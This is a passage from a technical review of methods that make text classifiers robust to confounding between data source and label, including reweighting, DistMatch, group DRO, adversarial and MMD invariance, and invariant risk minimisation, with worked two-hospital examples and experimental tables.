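Landeiro and Culotta found the small loss from adjusting for gender in tests on reviews of businesses in Scotland and Wisconsin from Yelp, a website where customers rate local businesses. They labelled reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and dropped three-star reviews. They adjusted for two variables at once with v = 1.

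In one experiment, the variables were the business's location and whether it sold food or drink. Adjustment improved F1 by up to 15% relative to plain logistic regression, and its F1 never fell below 98% of the plain model's. In the other experiment, the reviewer's gender replaced location. Adjustment still improved F1 by up to 20% when the link between sentiment and type of business changed, but it did slightly worse than no adjustment when the link between sentiment and gender changed.

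Landeiro and Culotta's classifier for predicting gender from a review had an F1 of only 0.64. Sentiment was easy to recognise from the text, with an F1 of 0.95 without a shift, so adjustment had little to correct. They did not separately test their explanation that the extra gender features caused overfitting.

Checking how well a classifier can predict the variable, as they suggest, is more useful for ruling adjustment out than for justifying it. Even if the variable is easy to predict, the source may be obvious from words that the label classifier hardly uses, or the source's label rates may be unlikely to change. Most pooled corpora would probably pass the check, since their sources are usually much easier to recognise than the writer's gender in a restaurant review.

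### Other tests and uses

Most of the direct evidence on text comes from Landeiro and Culotta and from Ding's group, and both groups rely largely on subsampling for their tests. Ding mentions that he and other researchers had earlier found that adjustment reduced confounding bias on one more dataset, the notes about goals-of-care discussions. Tests by other groups on newly collected notes would add more than further simulations on the same corpora.

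Researchers in other fields have used the formula for different purposes. *CISepsis*, a method for detecting sepsis early, uses it to adjust for static patient information and clinical notes. Neither is a data source like a hospital or corpus, so its results would not show whether adjustment protects a classifier from changes in label rates between sources.

*TAPB*, which predicts whether a drug binds to a target protein, describes the exact formula as infeasible. The confounders are hidden biases that a model has learned, perhaps toward certain protein families, so nobody can record their values. Even if the values were known, the formula would require extra passes through a neural network for each example and each value. With two hospitals, computation is less of an obstacle because a source-aware network needs only two predictions per note.

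*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction* describes a less encouraging result from Neto and co-workers. They studied models that predict a disease from its effects, such as lung cancer from a cough. Models adjusted using only the original data were not robust when selection bias made the new population different. They recommended also using data from the new population.

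Their method simulates predictors without the confounder's influence, whereas backdoor adjustment adds the source as a feature, so the finding may not apply to backdoor adjustment. But it is consistent with the results on the Canadian speeches, where adjustment performed best only after the training set included politicians from the new parliament. The finding also matters for the Washington notes, because researchers selected them partly by their content. A hospital that plans to use a classifier trained on such notes would have good reason to label some of its own recent notes first.

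## Can the training data be rebalanced instead?

Unlike backdoor adjustment, which gives the model an extra input, rebalancing changes which documents are in the training set, or how much each one counts, until every source has the same positive rate. In the three-arrow diagram, this removes the link between source and label (arrow 2) from the training data. The hospitals still write differently, but a header that identifies hospital B no longer helps to predict drug abuse, so giving it weight does not reduce the training loss.

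### Ways to balance two hospitals

The table applies four methods to the two-hospital training data. For reweighting, the figures are weighted counts.

| | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 20 | 180 | 300 | 300 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Subsampling to equal rates | 20 | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Reweighting | 80 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
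| DistMatch | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |

Equal subsampling, which Landeiro and Culotta tested on Twitter users and film reviews, would keep only 80 of the 800 notes, because hospital A has just 20 positive ones. But label and source are independent as long as both hospitals have the same positive rate, and dropping 160 of A's negative notes gives both a rate of 50%. This keeps 640 notes, the most possible with equal rates, although only 40 come from A.

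Reweighting discards nothing. It multiplies each note's contribution to the training error by

w(y, z) = P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z)

The numerator is the share of notes the group would have if label and source were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. A's positives make up 2.5% of the notes but would make up 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% under independence, so each gets a weight of 4. A's negatives get 0.67, B's positives 0.8 and B's negatives 1.2. After weighting, both hospitals have a positive rate of 40%, and the overall rate and the hospitals' shares of the notes do not change.

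Reweighting also corrects the Simpson's paradox in the example of the word "needle", which appeared in 18% of positive notes and 21% of negative ones. After reweighting, the figures are 26% and 17.5%, so the word is correctly associated with positive notes.

Unequal weights make the results noisier, because a few notes have a large influence. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted notes that would carry the same information. A standard approximation is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 800² / 1,024, or 625. For hospital A alone, the effective sample size is only 100, from 200 notes. Weighting all four groups equally would add more noise, since each of A's positives would need a weight of 10, and the effective size of the whole set would fall to about 257.

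Matching, in which each pair of notes shares a hospital but not a label, trains the classifier on the difference between the two scores. For a linear classifier, this difference is

s(x₊) − s(x₋) = Σ_j w_j × (x₊_j − x₋_j)

where x₊ is the positive document and x₋ the negative one. A header that appears in both notes cancels out, so its weight has no effect on the training objective. Using each note at most once would give 20 pairs from A and 300 from B, the same 640 notes as subsampling to equal rates. Drawing a partner for every note uses all 800, but A's 180 negatives then have to share 20 positive partners.

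DistMatch, which Ding proposed in his dissertation, leaves the source with the higher positive rate unchanged and raises the other source's rate to match. Hospital A's rate has to rise from 10% to 50% while its total stays at 200 notes. DistMatch increases its positives from 20 to 100, by copying them or generating new ones, and keeps a random 100 of its 180 negatives. With plain copying, each positive appears about five times.

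These methods can give the same ranking but different probabilities. For the note whose content triples the odds, a model trained on the reweighted data would ideally predict 0.67 at either hospital. DistMatch and both kinds of subsampling raise the overall positive rate to 50%, so the prediction would be 0.75. Anyone who uses a fixed threshold would have to correct for this difference.

### Letting training find the worst group

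The weights can also depend on the model's errors. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It looks for the model θ that minimises

max_g (average loss of θ in group g)

where loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The idea suits a developer who does not know the deployment mix. Like worst-group accuracy, the highest group loss sets a limit for every mix, as long as the language within each group stays fixed. Training gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

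Suppose a model's losses are 0.9 on A's positives, 0.1 on A's negatives, 0.3 on B's positives and 0.4 on B's negatives. Its average loss is 0.31 on the two-hospital training mix and 0.46 on the deployment mix. Group DRO would instead select a model with a loss of 0.5 in every group, although that model is worse on both mixes. This selection guards against a deployment made up entirely of A's positives, which is a more pessimistic assumption than most hospitals need.

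Group DRO also fails if the network can memorise its training data. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The researchers split the pairs into six groups by their three labels and whether they contained negation. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

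| Training on MultiNLI | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | All test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Without early stopping, both models get almost every training pair right, so group DRO has hardly any training error left to redistribute. The same applies to fixed weights, because an error of zero multiplied by 4 is still zero. When training stops early, the model has to trade off accuracy between groups, and group DRO favours the worst one. Its worst-group accuracy is then about 12 points higher than with ordinary training, while its average accuracy is 1.4 points lower. A stronger penalty on large model weights had a similar benefit for image classifiers but did not help BERT.

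Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.22 to the loss for A's 20 positives and 0.06 to the loss for each of B's groups, so training gives more weight to A's positives than it would based on their training loss alone.

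Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) later questioned whether such methods are necessary in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They noticed that the usual benchmarks had very unequal classes and groups, and tried subsampling or reweighting the data to balance them. This matched the best worst-group accuracy of the time, with faster training and no additional settings to tune. They also found that information about groups matters more for choosing between models than for training them. A developer with few reliable source records might therefore do best to use them for a validation set that covers every group.

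*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains mathematically why discarding data can help a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary depends on its most difficult examples. If extreme feature values are fairly common, cutting all groups to the same size lowers the error in the worst group. Intuitively, a larger group is likely to contain more extreme examples, which gives it more influence over the boundary. The proof depends on these conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that equal subsampling would help with 80 hospital notes and thousands of words.

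Ding tested group DRO on his pooled corpora with RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. With a training alpha of 0.2, the robustness slopes were −0.209 for cognitive distortions, −0.259 for hate speech and −0.049 for drug abuse. His RoBERTa models trained without group DRO in a related experiment had slopes of −0.211, −0.191 and −0.049, respectively. Worst-case AUPRC, averaged over the three tasks and training alphas of 0.2 and 5, was 0.68 with group DRO and 0.67 without it.

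The choice of groups might explain this lack of benefit. Ding's description does not make clear whether his groups were the two sources or the four combinations of source and label. Using B's header reduces a model's average training loss at both hospitals, so minimising the loss at the hospital where it is highest would not discourage the model from using the header. Minimising the loss in the worst combination of source and label would discourage this, because the header leads to large errors on A's positives.

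### How well DistMatch worked

Ding compared several ways to create the additional positives that DistMatch needs. Resampling copies existing documents. Word edits replace a few words with synonyms, or insert, swap or delete words at random, changing about a tenth of the text. Mixup works on the numbers that represent the text and blends two examples:

x_new = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y_new = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

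The blending share λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When the two labels differ, the new label is a fraction, such as 0.8.

Ding's experiments included a control that generated four new versions of every training document without balancing the sources. This enlarges the data but leaves the link between source and label intact. If balancing causes an improvement, the control should not show it. The table averages the results over his three tasks and training alphas of 0.2 and 5, using the absolute values of the slopes.

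| Classifier | Training data | Slope | Worst-case AUPRC | Best-case AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | Untreated | 0.112 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| | DistMatch, resampling | 0.053 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on Sentence-BERT | Untreated | 0.108 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| | DistMatch, resampling | 0.048 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa | Untreated | 0.168 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| | DistMatch, resampling | 0.070 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
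| | DistMatch, word edits | 0.054 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| | DistMatch, mixup | 0.080 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| | Fourfold, resampling | 0.045 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | Fourfold, word edits | 0.038 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| | Fourfold, mixup | 0.097 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

For logistic regression, resampling roughly halved the slope, and worst-case AUPRC rose in every setting. With Sentence-BERT embeddings and a training alpha of 0.2, it rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for cognitive distortions, from 0.63 to 0.72 for hate speech and from 0.84 to 0.91 for drug abuse. Mixup gave almost identical results, so blending embeddings apparently adds little for a linear classifier.

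Balancing reduces performance when the link between source and label persists. With embeddings, DistMatch raised AUPRC by about 0.085 in the worst case and lowered it by 0.05 in the best case. If the only possibilities were no shift and a complete reversal, balancing would raise the average AUPRC only if the chance of a reversal were above about 37%. A developer who expects most sites to keep their label rates might prefer the model trained without balancing.

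Ding reports that DistMatch improved robustness in every setting, but his figures contain an exception. For cognitive distortions with a training alpha of 5, balancing changed the slope with embeddings from 0.079 to −0.085, which is slightly steeper in the other direction. AUPRC was then higher in the nominal worst case (0.83) than in the best case (0.72). The slope was also negative after balancing at a training alpha of 0.2. Positives from the second source may be harder to recognise, which alone can produce a slope.

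The RoBERTa results are harder to interpret. The fourfold control with word edits has the flattest average slope, but mostly because the classifier has become poor. On hate speech with a training alpha of 0.2, its slope is 0.001 and its AUPRC is 0.50 in both the best and the worst case. Random scores would give the same AUPRC if half the test texts were positive.

Mixup helps even without balancing. Worst-case AUPRC rises from 0.57 to 0.73 in the fourfold control and to 0.78 with DistMatch, so about three quarters of the gain does not require equal label rates. Mixup probably helps because blended examples are harder to memorise. With resampling, however, DistMatch does much better than the control, which suggests that repeating every document several times is harmful.

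The untreated RoBERTa may also be an unusually weak baseline. Ding trained it for 20 passes through the data on cognitive distortions and hate speech, and for six on drug abuse. Its average worst-case AUPRC on the first two tasks was 0.41, whereas the untreated RoBERTa models in his related experiment reached 0.57. On drug abuse, the baseline did no worse than those models. Memorisation of the training texts over 20 passes, as in the MultiNLI experiment, could explain this pattern, although the test sets may also have differed. Against the stronger baseline, the overall gain from DistMatch with resampling would be about 0.05 instead of 0.14.

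### Does machine-written text become a new source?

Copies of A's 20 positive notes add no new ways to describe drug abuse. A language model could add some variety by rephrasing them. Ding used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, to write ten versions of each text in a cognitive distortion dataset, and got usable output for 763 of 800 texts. Most of the failures were refusals, which Ding attributes to safety training, since some of the messages contained harmful or biased content. Such refusals could remove the most severe examples of the category the classifier is supposed to detect.

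| Cognitive distortions, logistic regression | Slope, training alpha 0.2 | Slope, training alpha 5 | Worst-case AUPRC, 0.2 | Worst-case AUPRC, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, untreated | −0.216 | 0.079 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Sentence-BERT, resampling | −0.118 | −0.085 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Sentence-BERT, rephrasing | −0.145 | −0.044 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Words, untreated | −0.158 | 0.113 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
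| Words, resampling | −0.095 | 0.011 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Words, rephrasing | −0.085 | 0.062 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Rephrasing performed better than Ding's summary suggests. He concludes that it did relatively poorly, but he tried it only on cognitive distortions and compared its average with untreated results from all three tasks. With word features, this comparison gives a 2.9% drop in worst-case AUPRC. On cognitive distortions alone, worst-case AUPRC rises from 0.61 to about 0.67. Rephrasing beat the untreated model in every column of the table, although it didn't consistently beat plain copying.

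Two further tests examined the quality of the rephrased texts. In one, Ding trained BERT to detect distortions in original messages and applied it to both original and rephrased ones. Among the rephrased messages labelled as distorted, BERT gave nearly half a very low probability of containing a distortion, which suggests that many no longer expressed one. The comparison may exaggerate the damage from rephrasing if BERT had seen some of the original messages during training. Ding also noticed that the language model tended to make messages more positive.

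In the other test, a classifier learned to tell original messages from rephrased ones, and it did so accurately. Ding warns that this could create a new spurious correlation. The two-hospital counts show how serious it could be:

| Training notes after DistMatch with rephrasing | Positive | Negative | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, written by clinicians | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| A, rephrased by machine | 80 | 0 | 100% |
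| B, written by clinicians | 300 | 300 | 50% |

Hospital A's overall positive rate is now 50%, like B's. But a model that recognises machine-written text can treat it as a separate source that is always positive. Among the notes that clinicians wrote, A's rate is still 17%, compared with 10% before balancing. Deployment notes contain no machine rephrasing, so most of the original problem returns. Rephrasing the same share of notes in every group would stop machine style from predicting the label by itself. Word edits may also leave recognisable traces, since random swaps and deletions produce odd sentences.

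Newly generated text may also fail to match its intended label. In an earlier experiment that did not involve balancing sources, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write messages containing particular distortions. Adding these messages to BERT's training data reduced AUPRC on the two rarest distortions from 0.214 to about 0.15. Editing words instead raised it to 0.228, and translating messages into Spanish and back raised it to 0.222. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, so this result is little evidence of how well newer models would do.

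Counterfactual augmentation is a more targeted use of rewriting. It changes the features that the source influences and keeps those that determine the label, rather than producing extra positives. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) belongs to a line of research that draws on this idea. For the two hospitals, a language model could rewrite each of A's notes in B's style and each of B's notes in A's style, without altering the medical content. Keeping the originals as well would give 1,600 notes, with 320 positives and 480 negatives in each style. The positive rate would then be 40% in both styles, and the same among both original and machine-written notes.

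Even with this design, a flexible model could still use the hospital to predict the label if it detected both hospital style and machine writing, because among the original notes, B's would still be positive 50% of the time and A's 10%. The developer also has to decide what counts as style. A long list of opioid prescriptions may reflect the kind of patients a hospital treats, but it may also be real evidence of drug abuse, and removing it could change the correct label.

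### What balancing cannot fix

Balancing cannot add information about a rare group. If one of A's 20 positive notes contains an unusual misspelling, fivefold copying produces five positive notes with that misspelling and probably no negative ones. Reweighting has the same effect, because the note counts four times. A wrong label in this group is equally harmful. The developer also has to set aside validation notes before copying, because otherwise copies of the same note may end up in both the training and validation sets and spoil the evaluation.

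Reweighting cannot restore an empty group. In the dementia study, the weight formula for Wisconsin transcripts from people with dementia would divide by zero. DistMatch would have no examples to copy, and equal subsampling would discard all the data. Rewriting the ADReSS dementia transcripts in the Wisconsin style could fill the gap only if the rewrites were accurate, which nobody could check without real examples.

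Landeiro and Culotta point out that subsampling becomes impractical as the number of confounders grows, because more groups have few or no examples. Leaving variables out of the balancing is also risky. Suppose hospital B consists of two clinics with 300 notes each, and 80% of one clinic's notes are positive compared with 20% of the other's. B's overall rate is 50%, so DistMatch would leave its notes unchanged, and a model could still use each clinic's template to help predict the label.

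Balancing also leaves the model able to recognise the source. A pretrained network may distinguish Washington notes from MIMIC notes before it is trained on any labels, and training with equal label rates doesn't teach it to discard that distinction. This does no harm as long as the predictions don't depend on the source. But if a hospital later fine-tunes the model on new notes with unequal label rates, the predictions can quickly come to depend on it again. Methods that penalise a model for representing the sources differently try to remove the information about the source.

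## Can a model be trained to ignore the source?

In a neural text classifier, an encoder turns a document into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final layer turns those numbers into a prediction. Invariant training adds a penalty to the usual training loss so that the representation or the prediction depends less on the source. It does not reweight the training notes, and it needs each note's source only during training.

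The simplest penalty makes notes from the two hospitals look alike overall. When the hospitals have different label rates, this removes medical information along with the style.

### Training the encoder against a source classifier

Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described the best-known method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). It adds a second classifier, which predicts the source from the representation. The parts then train together towards different goals:

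source classifier: minimise L_source

encoder and label classifier: minimise L_label − λ × L_source

L_label is the error in predicting the label, L_source is the error in predicting the source, and λ sets the weight given to L_source. During training, the source classifier gets better at recognising hospital B's header, while the encoder, because of the minus sign, changes to make the header harder to recognise.

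In practice, one extra layer between the encoder and the source classifier is enough. Neural networks learn by passing a gradient, which measures how each weight affects the error, backwards from the output. Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal layer, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. They designed it for two datasets of which only one had labels, but with pooled hospital notes, both sources can contribute to L_label.

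The encoder's output can still contain information about the source even when the source error is high. In the two-hospital training data, a source classifier with no information does best by giving every note a 75% chance of coming from B, which produces a loss of 0.56. If the loss rises well above that, the source classifier is confidently wrong. A classifier that confidently named the wrong hospital for every note would have a very high loss, but reversing its answers would identify the correct hospital.

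The method also needs a recorded source for each training note. *Topics to Avoid* (2019) points out that most adversarial work on text assumes that the confounder is known in advance and comes with the training data. That paper and the adversarial method of Landeiro, Tran and Culotta both address unrecorded confounders. *Topics to Avoid* also cites a classifier that reached 69% accuracy in cross-validation on Reddit forums about European issues but only 36% outside them, which shows how large such a confounder's effect might be.

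### Measuring the difference directly

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the second classifier by measuring how far apart two sets of representations are. Gretton and colleagues proposed it in 2007 as a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, according to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021). The formula is

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)] + E[k(b, b′)]

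Here a and a′ are the representations of two random notes from hospital A, b and b′ are those of two random notes from B, and E is the average. The kernel k measures how similar two representations are. If notes from different hospitals are as similar as notes from the same hospital, the three terms cancel. Training then minimises L_label + λ × MMD².

The kernel determines which differences between the hospitals the penalty measures. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for all of A's notes, and is −1 for half of B's notes and +1 for the other half. The simplest kernel multiplies the values a and b of this number from two notes, which makes MMD² the squared difference between the hospitals' averages. Both averages are 0, so the penalty is zero even though this number identifies the hospital perfectly. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/2), gives an MMD² of 0.35. With this kernel, MMD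 is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) equivalently defines MMD as the largest difference between a function's averages on the two samples, over all functions in a certain family. Adversarial training also looks for such a difference but has to train a network to find it, whereas a kernel makes it possible to calculate MMD directly.

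### What overall invariance costs

As described so far, both methods aim for overall invariance, in which representations have the same distribution at both hospitals. But 94% of the positive notes in the two-hospital training data come from B, compared with 62.5% of the negative notes. A source classifier given only the correct label could therefore do better than guessing, and an encoder can't fully prevent this without discarding information about drug abuse.

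The loss of accuracy follows from counting errors. Suppose a classifier flags a share q of the notes at each hospital, when 10% of A's notes and 50% of B's are positive. The flagged share at A differs from the true share by |q − 0.1|, so at least that proportion of A's notes must have the wrong prediction. At B, the minimum is |q − 0.5|. Therefore

error at A + error at B ≥ |q − 0.1| + |q − 0.5| ≥ 0.4

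Flagging 10% of notes at both hospitals could give perfect predictions at A, but it would miss at least 40 positives per 100 notes at B. Flagging 50% could give perfect predictions at B, but it would produce at least 40 false alarms per 100 notes at A. A better encoder cannot remove these errors. Partial invariance that lets the flagged shares differ by 10 percentage points lowers the minimum sum of the two hospitals' error rates from 0.4 to 0.3.

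Ranking also gets worse. Suppose a score orders the notes perfectly within each hospital but has the same distribution at both. Some of A's negatives must then score as high as some of B's positives, so AUROC on the pooled training notes is 94% rather than 100%.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related limit:

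error at A + error at B ≥ ½ × (d_labels − d_representations)²

Here d_labels is the distance between the hospitals' label distributions, and d_representations is the distance between their representations. Each is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms. The result applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_representations. For positive rates of 10% and 50%, d_labels is 0.38, so if the representations match exactly, the errors must sum to at least 0.07. This bound is correct but much weaker than the 0.4 from counting, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the tightest.

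They also show that equal label rates don't make overall matching safe. In their example, one dataset's values lie between −1 and 0, with positives in the upper half, and the other's lie between 1 and 2, with positives in the lower half. Shifting both onto the range from 0 to 1 makes them match perfectly but places one dataset's positives on top of the other's negatives. Any classifier then gets each value wrong in exactly one dataset, so the two error rates sum to 1. This is mainly a danger when one dataset has no labels, because otherwise L_label would reveal the mistake.

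Zhao and colleagues used adversarial training to adapt classifiers between three collections of digit images with different proportions of each digit. The results fit the theory. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the original collection kept rising. Overfitting could produce a similar curve, so the pattern doesn't prove that unequal label rates caused the decline. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) nevertheless calls such algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ, and proposes matching the representations within each label instead.

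### Invariance within each label

Label-conditional invariance requires the classifier's predictions to have the same distribution on positive notes from A and B, and likewise on negative notes. A perfect classifier meets this requirement, since it flags every positive note and no negative ones at either hospital. The minimum of 0.4 doesn't apply because the share of notes flagged can differ between the hospitals.

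For example, a classifier that flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives at both hospitals flags 17% of A's notes and 45% of B's. Its error rates are 0.11 and 0.15, which sum to 0.26. To also satisfy overall invariance, it would have to flag the same share of notes at both hospitals. Because the label rates differ, it could do that only by flagging positives and negatives equally often, and its output would then contain no information about the label.

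Within-label invariance also protects against the change in label rates. If the language of each group stays fixed, positive notes have the same score distribution at every hospital, and the same is true of negative notes. AUROC then stays the same for any mix of hospitals and labels. AUPRC changes only with the overall positive rate, so the robustness slope is zero in a test that holds that rate constant.

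Veitch and colleagues explain when each kind of invariance is appropriate. They start from counterfactual invariance, which requires that

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

where X(z) is the text as it would have read under the value z. For the hospitals, this means that a patient's note gets the same prediction as it would have if someone at the other hospital had written it. Nobody observes both versions, so Veitch and colleagues work out what such a classifier's predictions must look like in ordinary data:

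| Causal direction | Why the label and Z are linked | What the predictions must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Common cause or selection | Independent of Z within each label |
| Text causes label | Common cause, no selection | Independent of Z overall |
| Text causes label | Selection, no common cause, purely spurious link | Independent of Z within each label |

In one of their tasks, a classifier predicts a film's star rating from a review, and Z is the film's genre. The label causes the text because the reviewer's opinion shapes the wording. The classifier should not change its prediction just because the review names a comedy actor instead of a romance actor. Reviews with the same rating should therefore get similar predictions in every genre, even if one genre has more good films.

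When the task is to predict how many readers will find a product review helpful, the text causes the label, and Z can be the reviewer's sentiment. Book buyers may write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily. Positive reviews then get more votes even if they are no better written, so a classifier that relies only on writing quality should give positive and negative reviews the same distribution of predictions. Ignoring the real difference in vote rates lowers its accuracy for as long as the difference lasts.

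Within-label invariance suits the Washington and MIMIC notes because a patient's history of drug abuse exists before a clinician writes about it. The choice is less clear for the hate speech corpora. Annotators wrote the texts in one corpus to be hateful or harmless, so the label came first, but the forum posts in the other existed before anyone labelled them. If the label rates differ mainly because of how researchers selected the texts, the within-label penalty is often still the recommended one in the table.

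The experiments support this distinction. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon clothing reviews with each penalty, measured using MMD. In one test, they marked common words such as "the" according to a random variable Z linked to the review score. Switching the marks changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the best within-label penalty and 2.8% with the best overall penalty. The overall penalty also had to be so strong that accuracy became very low.

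They then used sentiment as Z and set the share of positive labels to 30% in one sentiment group and 70% in the other. When the text caused the label, the ordinary model fell below chance accuracy after the link between sentiment and label reversed, and the overall penalty made accuracy more stable. When the label caused the text, the within-label penalty made the model most robust, and the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal direction slightly reduced accuracy on the training mix, as expected when a model stops using a predictive feature.

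The within-label penalty also improved BERT's accuracy on the worst group in MultiNLI, the sentence pairs where negation wrongly suggests contradiction, and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The overall penalty did not help. When the within-label penalty was too strong, BERT gave every pair the same label, so its accuracy on the worst group was zero.

Meeting the condition in the table does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because individual predictions can change even when the distributions match. Veitch and colleagues also warn against treating Z as a label for separate training domains. Their theory applies to a single pool of data that contains every value of Z. Pooled data from two hospitals can fit that description, but the theory does not imply that predictions should always be the same at both, because the right answer may depend on where a text comes from.

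The penalty is harder to apply when a group is small. Training usually calculates it on small batches of notes, and A's positives are only 2.5% of the two-hospital training data, so about 44% of random batches of 32 notes would contain none to compare with B's positives. A developer can draw batches that include every group, but not if a group is empty. In the dementia study, the Wisconsin speakers were all healthy, so the penalty could compare only healthy speakers. An overall penalty would be worse, because it would train the model to make the Wisconsin speakers resemble a group in which half have dementia.

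### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, rejected matching the representations' distributions because even the features that truly determine the label can become more or less common. Their method instead requires the relationship between the representation and the label to stay the same. It looks for an encoder Φ and a classifier w that

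minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), such that w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

An environment is a set of data collected under particular conditions, R_e is the average loss there, and w ∘ Φ means applying the classifier to the encoder's output. This problem is hard to solve because each environment has its own minimisation inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

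minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If changing w slightly would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss there is not zero, and the model incurs a penalty.

Their main illustration uses coloured digits. The label depends on whether a digit is below five, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. In training, a model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time, while one that uses only colour is right about 85% of the time if the two environments are the same size. The change from 80% to 90% between the training environments shows that colour's link to the label is unstable.

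Invariant risk minimisation does not stop a classifier from using the header if each hospital is an environment and the hospitals' label rates differ. This is because Arjovsky and colleagues' condition compares label rates only for representations that occur in both environments, and a representation that includes the header occurs in only one.

The approximate version has the same problem. With the logistic loss, the slope is the average of (p − y) × f, where p is the predicted probability, y is the label and f is p expressed as log-odds. A model that gives every note a 40% chance has f = −0.405, so its slope is −0.12 at A and 0.04 at B, and it is penalized. A model that predicts 10% for A and 50% for B has zero slope at both hospitals and a lower loss. The method therefore favors the model that relies entirely on the source.

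The method works better if each environment contains both hospitals but the link between hospital and label varies. Suppose 10% of notes at A and 50% at B are positive in one year, and 25% and 45% are positive in the next, while B supplies 75% of the notes in both years. The overall rate stays at 40%, so one classifier that uses only the medical wording can be best in both years. The best weight for the header falls from 2.2 to 0.9, so a model that uses the header incurs a penalty. Many pooled corpora have no second period like this, although a developer could create an equivalent by subsampling.

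Two environments may be too few, even if they are suitable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have a stable relationship with the label and others change with the environment. For linear encoders, the method reliably finds the stable features only if there are more environments than unstable features, so two environments can rule out only one unstable feature.

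For example, suppose one style feature averages 2 among positive notes in the first year and 1 in the second, while another averages 1 and then 2. Negative notes have the same averages with the opposite sign, and both features vary equally around their averages. Each feature's link to the label changes between years, but the sum of the two features averages 3 among positive notes in both years. The method would treat the sum as stable, although both links could reverse in the third year. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that such combinations can achieve a lower training loss than the best predictor that uses only stable features.

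Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear encoders is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features on almost all the training data but switches to the unstable ones for unfamiliar inputs. It incurs almost no penalty, yet it can be wrong on nearly all the data from an environment where the unstable links are reversed. They prove that this bad solution exists but don't show that training would find it. They also assume the same label rate in every environment, so their analysis doesn't cover the unequal rates at the two hospitals.

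Arjovsky and colleagues described their theorem as pessimistic about the number of environments needed, and said that two were often enough in their experiments. They left a guarantee for the non-linear case to future work. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) offers a causal approach to that case. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) cites later Bayesian and information-bottleneck variants of invariant risk minimization.

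### Tests under confounding shift

Ding tested MMD and adversarial training, but not invariant risk minimisation, on his three pairs of sources, again using RoBERTa. Each training set had 400 documents from each source, with a positive rate of 50% in one source and 10% in the other. Half the test documents came from each source, and half were positive, so random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.50. The ordinary models in the table come from his related experiment.

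| Task | Training alpha | Slope, MMD | Slope, adversarial | Worst-case AUPRC, ordinary | Worst-case AUPRC, MMD | Worst-case AUPRC, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distortions | 0.2 | −0.093 | 0.249 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| | 5 | 0.038 | −0.068 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Hate speech | 0.2 | −0.118 | 0.279 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
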